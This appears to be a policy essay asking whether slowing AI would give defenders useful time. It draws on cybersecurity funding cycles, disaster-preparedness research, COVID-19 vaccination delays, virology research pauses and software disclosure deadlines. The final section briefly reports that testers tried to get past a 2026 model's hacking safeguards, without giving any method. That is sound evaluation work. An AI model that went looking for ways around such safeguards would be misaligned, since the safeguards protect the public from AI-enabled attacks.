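In December 2020 a security company discovered that Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the spies used them to break into nine federal agencies and roughly a hundred companies. In March 2021 Congress put $1 billion into the modernization fund. It added nothing for 2022 and $50 million for 2023, then took back $100 million the next year. By the end of 2025, the fund's legal authority had lapsed. The fund is a clear example of a panic-neglect cycle, although agencies could keep spending the $1 billion for several years after Congress lost interest.

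The third breach was at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. In May 2021 a ransomware gang got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers in the Southeast emptied filling stations. Federal security guidelines for pipelines had been voluntary, but within three weeks of the attack the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required pipeline companies to report attacks, and in July it ordered specific protections.

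The TSA has renewed these rules every year since, under presidents of both parties. They cost the government little, and they apply to a small number of companies that can pass the expense on to customers. Other cybersecurity mandates have fared worse. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water systems, three states and the water industry's associations sued, and the agency withdrew the order within eight months. President Biden issued an executive order in May 2021, after both SolarWinds and Colonial. It led to a rule requiring companies that sell software to the government to vouch for how they made it, which the Trump administration dropped in January 2026. The administration had already dismissed the members of a review board that the executive order created, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

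Rules have therefore outlasted funding in some cases, but only where nobody with enough influence to remove them wanted to. A law passed after the Colonial Pipeline attack requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The requirement depends on regulations that the government had not finished by March 2026, four years after the law passed.

### Grants for states and the cuts at CISA

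Towns and counties run water plants, emergency call centers and schools, and most have no cybersecurity staff. In November 2021 Congress committed $1 billion over four years to help states and localities improve their cybersecurity, and required states to pass on at least 80 percent to local governments. Splitting that 80 percent evenly among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments would have given each about $2,200 a year, so states mostly bought shared services or picked a few projects.

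Congress had committed the money in advance, so it arrived each year whether or not cyberattacks were in the news. The annual amount fell as scheduled, from $400 million in 2023 to $100 million in 2025. States were slow to use the money. By August 2024 they had put about $172 million into 839 projects, according to the Government Accountability Office. The program's authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. A January 2026 spending bill would extend both the grants and the modernization fund through September, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Extending the program doesn't by itself add another billion dollars.

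The grants were meant to work alongside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns companies and local governments about threats and tests their defenses. CISA's yearly budget rose from about $2.0 billion in 2020 to $2.9 billion in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget by nearly $500 million and the agency's funded positions from 3,732 to 2,649, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025).

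Congress resisted, but its January bill still set the budget at $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than the year before. Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) describes instructions that CISA keep the staff Congress was paying for. ASIS International's *2027 federal budget proposal* puts the cut at $130 million to $300 million, depending on how one counts. After inflation, $2.6 billion in 2026 is worth about the same as the 2020 budget, so almost none of the increase that followed SolarWinds and Colonial is left.

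CISA's staff shrank much more than its budget. By mid-2025 nearly 1,000 people, about a third of the workforce, had left or been removed, according to press reports cited by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in March 2026 refers to a vacancy rate of about 40 percent in the agency's main work areas. That month CISA's acting director announced plans to hire more than 300 people. Experienced analysts who have taken other jobs will be hard to replace, even if the budget recovers.

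These cuts came only months after the discovery of the phone company break-ins, which officials of both parties called among the worst in the country's history, so fading attention does not explain them. The White House objected to CISA's earlier work on election misinformation, which it regarded as censorship. As with mRNA vaccines, CISA lost support because of a political fight over something it had done during an earlier emergency.

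### Constant attacks and uneven protection

A company that expects to be attacked every year treats security as an ordinary running cost. In the earlier invented example, this means the ordinary budget is large compared with the jump after a crisis. An extra year gained by slowing AI would bring more than $200 billion of security spending worldwide, even without a panic. Companies don't fund pandemic preparedness this way, because hardly any would bear enough of the cost of an epidemic to pay for preventing one.

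However, companies don't always learn from constant attacks. In February 2024 criminals entered Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, through a remote-access portal that required only a password. Attackers had used the same weakness against Colonial Pipeline almost three years earlier, in a heavily publicized breach. Change Healthcare belonged to UnitedHealth, one of the largest companies in the world, which had the money to fix it. Hospitals and pharmacies across the country went unpaid for weeks, so other organizations bore some of the losses.

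For smaller organizations, money often is the reason. The security specialist Wendy Nather uses the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organization cannot protect itself. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, 35 percent of small organizations said their cyber resilience was inadequate, seven times the share in 2022. The share among large organizations had fallen by nearly half. These are self-assessments, and some small organizations may have become more honest about their defenses. But Hajizada and colleagues found that only 2 percent of the sites in their 2022 data had products covering all five basic security functions. In 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating a law requiring them to assess risks and plan for emergencies. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

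So the first premise fails for worldwide security spending, which doubled in eight years, and holds quite well for the modernization fund and CISA. It does not describe a small water utility, whose spending never jumped and which therefore had no increase to lose when attention moved on. An extra year would leave the utility's security roughly unchanged unless someone else paid for the work or did it, and its customers depend on it however well the local bank is protected.

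The attacks that keep security budgets up are mostly ordinary crime. They give companies good reason to buy backups and stronger logins, which would also help against AI-enabled attackers. Companies have much less reason to prepare for an attack that disables many utilities at once, because none has yet experienced one and most of the losses would fall on other people.

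## Why spending follows disasters

This history matters for an AI slowdown only if the causes of the rise and fall in spending would also be present during one. If legislators neglect prevention because nobody thanks them for it, slower AI progress would not change their minds. But if prevention lags because a vaccine plant takes years to build, extra time would help a great deal.

### What voters reward

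Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential votes in about 3,100 American counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided this spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. Then they estimated how each kind of spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in the vote.

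Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.8 percentage points there, and an estimated $27,000 of relief bought one vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

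That imbalance was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising preparedness spending by 1 percent over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1 percent. Because the damage was about 70 times as large as the spending, each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within four years. Assuming a 4 percent interest rate and protection that wears out at 6 percent a year, they estimate that the benefit over all later years totals about $15 for each dollar spent. The US Chamber of Commerce has a similar estimate of $13, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

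Given the margin of error around the 0.1 percent, the $15 figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be an excellent return. The figure is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably prevent less.

Voters seem more willing to fund preparedness in surveys. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness, while the federal government had been giving it about 3 percent. Respondents who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more on average.

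*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69 percent said they would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent said the opposite. The survey also described governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

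The few real votes on this question went the same way as the survey answers, which may not reflect how people vote. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures had put on the ballot since 1990. Voters approved nine of them, a slightly higher share than for all measures that legislatures put on the ballot. Some of these votes came soon after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Katrina, California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood defenses. Experts had called the state's flood risk a "ticking time bomb" before the hurricane.

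The surveys and the election results are consistent if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Everyone in the governor experiment learned what the governor had spent, whereas few people know what the federal government spends on flood control in their county. A relief check is hard to miss, and Healy and Malhotra found that even relief won the president votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid a town to clear debris.

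Legislators also seem to misjudge the public. For *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed both groups and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. The legislators were still more willing to spend on relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

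So public opposition probably isn't holding prevention back, but public support does weaken as a crisis recedes. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, most people still put prevention first, but support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the drop in support for relief.

### How quickly concern fades

Flood insurance sales measure fading concern more precisely. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a house that has just flooded, so a change in the number of policies after a flood mostly reflects a change in demand.

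Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance in 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person rose 8 percent from the year before. The increase peaked at 9 percent a year later and then shrank, and after nine years it was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern repeated when another flood hit the same community.

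The increase therefore had a half-life of roughly four and a half years if a quarter of the peak was left nine years later, or a little under three years if only a tenth was left. Both are longer than the two years in the earlier invented example, so a one-year delay starting six years after the crisis would bring between 3.9 and 5.7 billion dollars of spending, compared with 3.1 billion in that example. The federal grants to hospitals and health departments shrank much more slowly, so household behavior is at best a loose guide to budgets.

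There are two main explanations for the curve. One is that people forget, or judge the danger by whatever comes to mind most easily. The other is that they revise their estimate of the risk as evidence comes in, and a year without a flood is evidence too. Gallagher tested a standard version of the second explanation, in which a homeowner estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

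Here S is the number of floods in the past t years, and α and β represent the homeowner's initial belief. With fifty years of records and a weak initial belief, one more flood can raise this estimate by at most about two percentage points. In Gallagher's simulations, the model generally predicted too small a jump in insurance and too slow a decline.

The curve fits much better if older floods count for less. If each year counts for four-fifths as much as the year after it, a new flood can raise the estimate by up to 20 percentage points, and it loses two-thirds of its weight in five years. This doesn't show that homeowners forgot, because they may wrongly believe that old floods are weak evidence about the present risk, or they may have moved in since the last one. Gallagher found that insurance fell back faster in growing towns, which have more newcomers, but counties where many people moved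 in did not show a clearly different pattern.

Purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The effect was no weaker in places far from the flood or in places whose flood history had little in common with that of the flooded area. People seem to have responded more to the news coverage than to what the flood implied about the risk to their own homes.

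In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, Kousky (2017) found that a federal rule explains much of the increase. A hurricane on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts raised flood insurance purchases by 7.2 percent, and the effect was gone within three years. But households that accept federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance, and without the policies this rule required, the increase was only 1.5 percent. If the same is true elsewhere, Gallagher's curve partly measures how long people comply with a rule, and fear accounts for less of it.

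The increase in flood insurance after a disaster doesn't always disappear. Petkov and Ortega (2025) found in *Learning from experience* that after one large storm, the increase vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but lasted in areas just outside it, where insurance is entirely voluntary. People outside the zone may have just learned that they were at risk, which people inside already knew. A warning shot from AI might likewise have a more lasting effect on people who had not thought the danger applied to them.

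Bechtel and Mannino found no reliable link between having been through a disaster and wanting more of the budget to go to preparedness, including when they used county records of damage and injuries. Public spending probably jumps after a disaster more because politicians are suddenly paying attention to the subject than because victims have changed their minds about prevention.

### Neglect without forgetting

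New Orleans residents still remembered Katrina in 2008, but they had clearly moved on to other problems. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The real drop was smaller, because the second poll asked for one priority instead of two.

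Even a government that remembers the last disaster may have good reason to underfund prevention. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, by Fan, Kim and colleagues, describes preventing and containing pandemics as global public goods, because the benefits reach far beyond the country that pays. Suppose a laboratory that watches for new diseases costs $10 million a year and prevents $40 million in expected losses, but only $6 million of those losses would fall on the country that runs it. That country would spend more than it saved, and so would a neighbor in the same position. Fan and colleagues add that governments tend to value immediate benefits over later ones, especially where present needs are severe.

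Companies face a similar problem when a breach would mostly harm their customers. Once a disaster is under way, a government's or company's own losses are often large enough for it to act alone, which is one reason money for response is easier to find than money for prevention.

Another common explanation is that one president pays for a levee and a later one gets the credit when it holds. Healy and Malhotra doubt that this is the main reason. About 45 percent of preparedness spending went to projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, and voters did not reward those either. This test is not decisive, because a levee finished in two years may not face a flood for another twenty. But when disaster struck counties that had received preparedness money earlier, the president's party got no detectable benefit from that spending. Nobody seems to get the credit, so even a party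 that expects to stay in power lacks that reason to invest.

Yearly budgets make this worse. The whole cost of a new stockpile appears in the year a legislature pays for it, while most of the benefit comes later, if at all. Cuts are tempting because they save money now and the harm probably won't appear before the next vote. The U.S. Congress often fails to pass spending bills by the start of the fiscal year, so agencies run on temporary funding that usually continues existing programs but bars new ones.

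A project can also keep its funding and still finish too late. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. Officials later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005.

Prevention also competes with other emergencies for money. In the three years before the 2000 election, the federal government spent $1.59 per person preparing for natural disasters. In the three years before the 2004 election it spent 53 cents, because attention had moved to terrorism after September 11. If grants to fire departments, mostly for terrorism, are included, preparedness spending rose to $3.55 per person. Similarly, in 2016 the Obama administration took money from Ebola work to fight Zika.

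Money may arrive faster than agencies can absorb it, and a spending deadline favors equipment they can buy quickly. A sudden increase also creates commitments that outlast it. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003, then let it stagnate. By then the institutes had promised much of their later budgets to multiyear grants, and universities had hired researchers who needed new ones. The success rate for grant applications fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006. The doubling came from a political campaign for medical research, but money approved in a panic could cause the same problem.

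### What extra time would change

An AI slowdown would leave several of these causes in place. Senators would get no more credit for funding disease surveillance than they do now. Most of the benefit would still go to other countries, and Congress would still vote on the money every year.

Other causes would get worse as a slowdown went on. Concern would have more time to fade, and the officials who had argued for the slowdown would leave office. There would also be more time for an emergency to divert money from preparedness. If emergencies that large came at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one would be 18 percent during a one-year slowdown and 86 percent during a ten-year one. A later deadline could also encourage the kind of drift that delayed the levees in New Orleans.

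Quiet years could also mislead people. A homeowner can learn a little about a river from ten years without a flood. If governments held AI back for ten years and no AI-enabled attack occurred, people would learn much less about what would happen once the slowdown ended. Those years might still reassure people who learn the way Gallagher's homeowners seem to.

Extra time would help most with work that is slow for practical reasons. A vaccine plant that takes five years to build would help little against a danger expected in three, so a sensible legislator might refuse to fund it. A slowdown of two or more years would make the plant worth starting. Agencies could also spread a sudden increase in funding over several years if the law allowed it.

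A slowdown gives a regulator more time to train inspectors, but the extra time helps only if there is money to train more of them. For example, a regulator might want 1,000 inspectors to check the computer security of water systems and be able to train 200 a year. If the dangerous AI system is three years away, 600 will be ready in time, and a one-year slowdown raises that to 800. But if the legislature pays for only 400, the regulator will have trained them all after two years, and the slowdown adds none.

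## Earlier cases of deliberately bought time

A few earlier delays offer a test of the skeptical argument's second premise, that time without sustained work does little to strengthen defenses. Several governments kept COVID-19 rare for a year or more, virologists twice stopped risky experiments, and people who find software flaws routinely wait before publishing them. In each case, somebody accepted real drawbacks to gain time to prepare.

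### COVID-19 in Hong Kong and China

In 2020, China, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Australia used closed borders, quarantine and lockdowns to hold back COVID-19. When vaccines became available around the end of that year, most of their residents had never caught the virus. Health officials could therefore still vaccinate nearly everyone before the virus reached them, which was no longer possible in Europe and the United States. Vaccinating old people was most urgent because they were by far the most likely to die.

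Hong Kong had most of 2021 to vaccinate its older residents. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim et al., 2022) reports that by 23 December, 80 percent of people aged 30 to 59 had received two doses, but only 45 percent of people in their seventies and 18 percent of those aged 80 and over had. The Omicron variant began spreading two weeks later. By 21 March 2022 it had killed 5,906 people, and the daily death rate had become one of the highest reported anywhere in the pandemic.

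Unvaccinated people aged 80 and over died at 6.4 times the rate of those with two doses. At the two-dose rate, about 2,600 fewer of them would have died. Vaccination probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the frailest people may have been the least likely to get vaccinated.

Hong Kong's early success against COVID-19 seems to have made the delay less useful. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* suggests that two years of good control there may have reduced the urgency of vaccinating vulnerable people. Singapore treated containment as temporary, to last until most vulnerable people were protected. At the worst point of the Omicron wave, deaths were 169 percent above normal in Hong Kong and 34 percent in Singapore, according to *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality*. Vaccination among Hong Kong residents aged 80 and over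 sped up as people died, and two-dose coverage in that group reached 39 percent by late March.

China had nine more months after Hong Kong's wave peaked. *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China*, published in May 2022, projected that an uncontrolled wave could kill about 1.55 million people. About 52 million people aged 60 and over were still not fully vaccinated. The share of that age group with two doses rose from about 80 percent in the spring to 85.6 percent in August. By November it had reached only 86.4 percent, according to Reuters' *China to ramp up COVID vaccinations for elderly*. At that pace, vaccinating the rest of that age group would have taken more than four years.

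Deng and Grépin (2024), in *Achilles' heel*, describe how this happened. China began mass vaccination in December 2020 with health workers, border staff and other exposed groups, and did not officially open it to people over 60 until April 2021. One reason was a lack of evidence, because only 612 of the more than 40,000 volunteers in the main trial of the Sinopharm vaccine were over 60. Officials also argued that vaccinating younger adults would protect their parents at home. Early guidance warned people with unstable chronic illnesses against the vaccine, which worried many old people whose conditions were under control. The government later urged them to get vaccinated, but it had spent months advising caution, and so little virus was circulating that they had little reason to fear it.

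On 29 November 2022 China's government announced a plan to vaccinate the elderly faster. Only 65.8 percent of people aged 80 and over had completed even the first course, according to the State Council's *Vaccination action plan to target elderly* (2022). Eight days later the government abandoned its zero-COVID policy, and about nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks.

Nobody knows exactly how many died, because China has not published full death records. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over, with a range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. Xiao, Wang and colleagues counted obituaries of staff at three universities in Beijing and Harbin. Deaths there rose in step with internet searches for words such as "crematorium", so they used searches in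 other provinces to estimate deaths across the country.

University staff and pensioners are older and better off than most people, which could bias the estimate in either direction. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, found national estimates of between 0.71 and 1.87 million excess deaths and rated all of them at high risk of bias. Two studies that used official death records from parts of Shanghai are more reliable, and both found more than two and a half times the usual number of deaths.

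Even so, the delay may have saved lives overall. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the source of the lowest national estimate, also finds about 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal during the zero-COVID years. The net result would be 767,000 fewer deaths than normal. With Xiao and colleagues' estimate of 1.87 million, it would be about 390,000 more deaths than normal, though the two teams used different baselines. China's experience is therefore better evidence that time can be wasted than that delay is worthless. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) use it as a warning about AI models held back for defenders, writing in *Beyond Glasswing* that China's delay "was hiding a problem rather than solving it".

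### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand was also slow to vaccinate at first, partly because of vaccine supply. When the Delta variant arrived on 17 August 2021, only 38 percent of eligible people had received a dose, according to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*. The government locked the country down again, and in October it promised to loosen restrictions once 90 percent of eligible people in every health district had two doses. It loosened them in December, before every district had reached that target, but by the end of the year more than 80 percent of the whole population had two doses.

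When Omicron reached New Zealand, 95 percent of people aged 60 and over had received two vaccine doses. Infections climbed much as they had in Hong Kong, but daily deaths peaked at 2.1 per million people, compared with 38 in Hong Kong. The Public Health Communication Centre cites an estimate that vaccines had saved 6,650 lives by mid-2023. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2025) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 2,849, or 2 percent above normal. The figure was close to 10 percent in many comparable countries.

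An official inquiry concluded that New Zealand's "breathing room" before Delta was "not used to best effect", according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). Officials had no plan for what to do if elimination failed. Chris Hipkins, the minister in charge at the time, agreed that everyone had concentrated on the immediate problem and that a separate group should have been planning further ahead. As a result, Aucklanders spent months in lockdown. In its second report, the inquiry recommended that a future government describe elimination as temporary from the start, according to the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*.

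Australia's vaccine rollout also began slowly, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* attributes to a lack of vaccine and logistical problems. In July 2021 federal and state leaders agreed to ease restrictions when 70 and then 80 percent of people aged 16 and over had two doses. More than 90 percent had them by the end of the year. The Burnet Institute (2025) estimates that 55,000 more Australians would have died by 2023 if Australia had experienced the death rates of Britain or the United States.

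| Place | Two doses before the main wave | Deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 49% of ages 60+, 18% of ages 80+ | 5,906 from COVID-19 in eleven weeks | 800 |
| China | 86% of ages 60+, 66% of ages 80+ | 0.71–1.87 million excess, in two to three months | 500–1,330 |
| New Zealand | 95% of ages 60+ | 2,849 excess, in four years | 560 |
| Australia | over 90% of ages 16+ | 31,000 excess, in almost five years | 1,200 |

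Even by the lowest estimate, China lost about as large a share of its population in three months as New Zealand did in four years. The difference in vaccination rates can't fully explain this. New Zealand mostly used Pfizer's mRNA vaccine, while China relied on its own vaccines, which worked less well against Omicron. China never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for its general population.

New Zealand and Australia also had outside help. The vaccines they waited for came mainly from companies in the United States and Europe, where the virus was spreading and governments were paying for crash programs such as Operation Warp Speed. A worldwide AI slowdown might not have similar help, because slowing every leading AI company at once could also delay AI tools for defense.

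### Two pauses in virus research

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The experiments could help health agencies recognize dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but they could also start a pandemic if a virus escaped or somebody copied the method. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss it.

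The researchers ended up stopping for a year. In March 2012, the US government told its agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins for seven kinds of worrying experiment. In February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their halt, HHS published conditions for funding more work of this kind on H5N1, including that applicants show there was no safer way to answer their question. So the pause did lead to rules, although journals had published both ferret papers in full halfway through it.

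The rules settled the matter only briefly. In the summer of 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped H5N1. Neither accident involved an experiment like Fouchier's, but they made assurances about laboratory safety harder to believe. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause halted 21 projects at first, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

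This pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government had studied the risks and written a policy, which took more than three years. NIH hired the company Gryphon Scientific to study the risks, and its report ran to more than a thousand pages. Gryphon could compare the risk of altered viruses with that of ordinary ones, but it could not estimate how likely a laboratory was to start an outbreak because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Nobody was assigned to collect that data during the pause, although three years would have been enough time to start.

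The policy of December 2017 called for funding agencies to refer the riskiest proposals to a review panel at HHS. The panel saw only a handful over the next five years, because it reviewed only what agencies referred. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that HHS had never explained how likely a dangerous result had to be before an agency should refer a project.

One grant from the time of the pause illustrates the difficulty. In 2016 NIH questioned whether the pause covered experiments by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It let the work go ahead provided that EcoHealth reported any altered virus that grew much better than the original. NIH later accused the group of being slow to report that one such virus had made mice sicker, which EcoHealth denied. (The viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19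 to have been its source.)

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. They missed that deadline, so the United States was still rewriting its rules more than a decade after the ferret experiments. Officials used the time bought by the two pauses to produce studies and policies, but it is doubtful that laboratories became much safer as a result.

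### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Software security uses a much shorter delay, called a disclosure deadline, and it works better. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, then publishes it after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not a patch is ready. The deadline is a compromise between publishing at once, which would alert attackers before a patch existed, and keeping the flaw secret until the maker fixes it, which could take years, during which an attacker might find the same flaw.

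The best-known deadlines are those of Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. If the maker releases a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. A maker that has nearly finished its patch can ask for 14 extra days. Since July 2025, the team has also announced flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the maker and product but giving no details that would help an attacker (Willis, 2025). Project Zero's public list from November 2026 includes a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

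According to Schoen (2022), the team reported 376 flaws under this system between 2019 and 2021, and makers had fixed 93.4 percent of them by early 2022. About 84 percent of the fixes came within 90 days and another 10 percent in the extra two weeks. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years. This way of buying time has a long record, with 2,131 flaws put under a 90-day deadline as of July 2025, according to the updated disclosure FAQ from Google Project Zero (2019).

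In a 2010 study of patch releases, Arora and colleagues estimated that publishing a software flaw made the software's maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This suggests that the threat of publication is part of why makers began releasing patches faster, though they might have been getting faster anyway.

The record also makes the system look better than it is, because almost two-thirds of the 376 flaws were in software from Microsoft, Apple or Google, which can afford large security teams. A volunteer maintainer has the same 90 days and no staff. The deadline also puts no pressure on users to update, as continued downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions showed.

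### What the well-used time had in common

People seem to have used the extra time rather than wasted it when they knew when it would end, somebody was clearly responsible for the work, a remedy already existed, and delay hurt whoever had to act.

| Case | Known end | Who had to act | Remedy in hand | Cost of delay to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong and China, before Omicron | no | health officials | yes, though weaker in China | little, while the virus stayed out |
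| New Zealand and Australia, late 2021 | vaccination targets | health officials and the public | yes | restrictions continued |
| H5N1 halt | 60 days, then extended | nobody in particular | no | mostly fell on researchers |
| US funding pause | no | HHS and the White House | no | mostly fell on researchers |
| Disclosure deadlines | usually 90 days | the software's maker | usually | publication of the flaw |

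Having a remedy was clearly not enough, since Hong Kong had two good vaccines and plenty of doses. The factor in the last column seems to matter more. During the funding pause, virologists lost money and time, while the officials writing the policy could take another year without suffering for it. Australians who wanted to travel or reopen a restaurant had a reason to get vaccinated, and so did their neighbors.

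Fear could instead explain why countries vaccinated quickly. New Zealand and Australia vaccinated fastest while Delta was spreading, and Hong Kong sped up once Omicron was killing people. But fear alone didn't sustain vaccination in China. Two-dose coverage among older people there rose after the outbreaks in Hong Kong and Shanghai in early 2022, then stalled by late summer with tens of millions still unprotected. That looks like a small panic-neglect cycle within a period of bought time. Public fear also seems unnecessary in software, where makers fix hundreds of flaws that most people never hear about.

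### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

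The letter proposed a pause of at least six months but named no condition for ending it. Under the proposal, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules together, with no one designated to lead the work. Those rules did not yet exist and the science behind them was immature, which was close to Amodei's objection at the time. The letter called for governments to step in if companies refused to pause, but a company that paused and accomplished nothing could have started training again in September without penalty.

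By this test, the six months would probably have resembled the H5N1 halt, producing useful meetings, some rules and an extension. The letter also called for new regulators, audits and money for safety research, but it included no tasks for hospitals, water utilities or vaccine makers.

No company announced a pause, so nobody can check this directly. Some of what the signers wanted happened anyway. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, Britain set up an AI safety institute in November, and OpenAI published a safety policy in December. AI development continued throughout, which suggests that a first set of rules could be written without a pause, but it is little evidence of whether a pause would have led to better ones.

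The four conditions are an uncertain guide. They come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, and disclosure deadlines meet all four, so it is hard to tell which one matters most. The tasks in those cases were also narrower than defending a society against AI. A vaccination campaign has to deliver the same few injections to everyone, and a maker facing a disclosure deadline usually has one flaw to correct. People preparing for AI-enabled attacks would have to guess at some of the threats, and a new model could make their work out of date.

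These cases are a better guide to particular tasks than to a slowdown as a whole. Patching flaws that defenders have already found is nearly the same task as before, so a deadline should still help, at least where the software's maker has staff to do the work. Screening DNA orders is a remedy that officials could already require of companies, but the virology pauses show how long officials can take to write a rule when they face no consequences for delay.

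Replacing old computers at thousands of small utilities is more like vaccinating Hong Kong's over-80s. In both cases a remedy exists, but the people who need it most are the hardest to reach and have little reason to hurry until something goes wrong. A two-year slowdown could easily pass without much of the replacement work getting done, unless each utility had a deadline, the money to meet it and a regulator who would notice if it was missed.

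## Restricted AI releases in 2026 and what defenders did with the time

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing program, it let selected organizations use the model to find and repair flaws first. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

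The restricted releases of 2026 are the closest so far to a direct test of the skeptical argument. Before any disaster had happened, defenders had warning of a specific danger, a tool for dealing with it, and a limited time before attackers had the same tool.

### How long the head start lasted

About fifty organizations had access to Mythos Preview in the first two months. On 2 June Anthropic said about 150 more would get access once they met its security requirements. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

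By that measure the head start lasted nine weeks, but Fable 5 came with safeguards. Separate AI systems screen for requests about hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. Only the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which is the same model without that restriction. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress in a short test.

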